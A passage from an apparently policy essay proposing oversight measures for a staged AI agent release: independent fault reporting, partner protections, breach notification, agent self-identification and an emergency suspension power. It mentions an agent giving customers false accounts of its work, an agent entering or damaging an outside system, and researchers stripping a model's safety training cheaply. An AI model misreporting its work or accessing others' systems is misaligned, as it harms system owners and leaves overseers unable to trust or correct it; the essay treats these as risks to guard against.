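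Partners could report problems to a safety team that has no sales targets, with a copy to an outside evaluator, because an account representative who hopes to renew a contract may soften a complaint or forget to pass it on. Anthropic already gives employees more than one person to whom they can report breaches of its safety policy and promises them protection from retaliation. Preview partners could have the same. This would not help when a customer believes an agent's false account of its work, because that customer would have nothing to report.

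The contract also forbids the developer to cut off a partner for reporting a fault, and lets partners discuss faults with each other. If the developer withdraws the agent, every partner gets the previous model at no charge. A small company that depends on the product therefore risks less by reporting faults honestly. The contract can't protect a partner from the government, which took Mythos 5 away from all the Glasswing partners, or from legal action by its own clients.

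When the agent enters or damages someone else's system, the developer tells the owner within 72 hours of finding out. The agent also identifies itself in its web traffic and gives a contact address, so that an owner who notices strange activity knows whom to call. The owner of the Australian portal had neither a notice nor a contact address. The developer's lawyers will dislike giving notice, because it is also evidence for a lawsuit. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, has written that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not shield them. That is right, but liability gives companies a reason to keep quiet, so the law should require them to notify victims. Notification will still fail when the developer doesn't know about the harm, or when a criminal using the agent removes the identifying information.

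Finally, one named person outside the product team can suspend the agent at any hour without asking the chief executive, and the developer rehearses a suspension before stage 1. This power is for failures that would spread before a committee could meet, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Suspension ends the harm only if no one else has a copy of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a large open model for less than $200, and thieves could do the same to stolen weights. Suspending the agent also hurts people who rely on it. A clinic that uses it to schedule operations would lose it in the middle of a working day, so the rehearsal should include the clinic.
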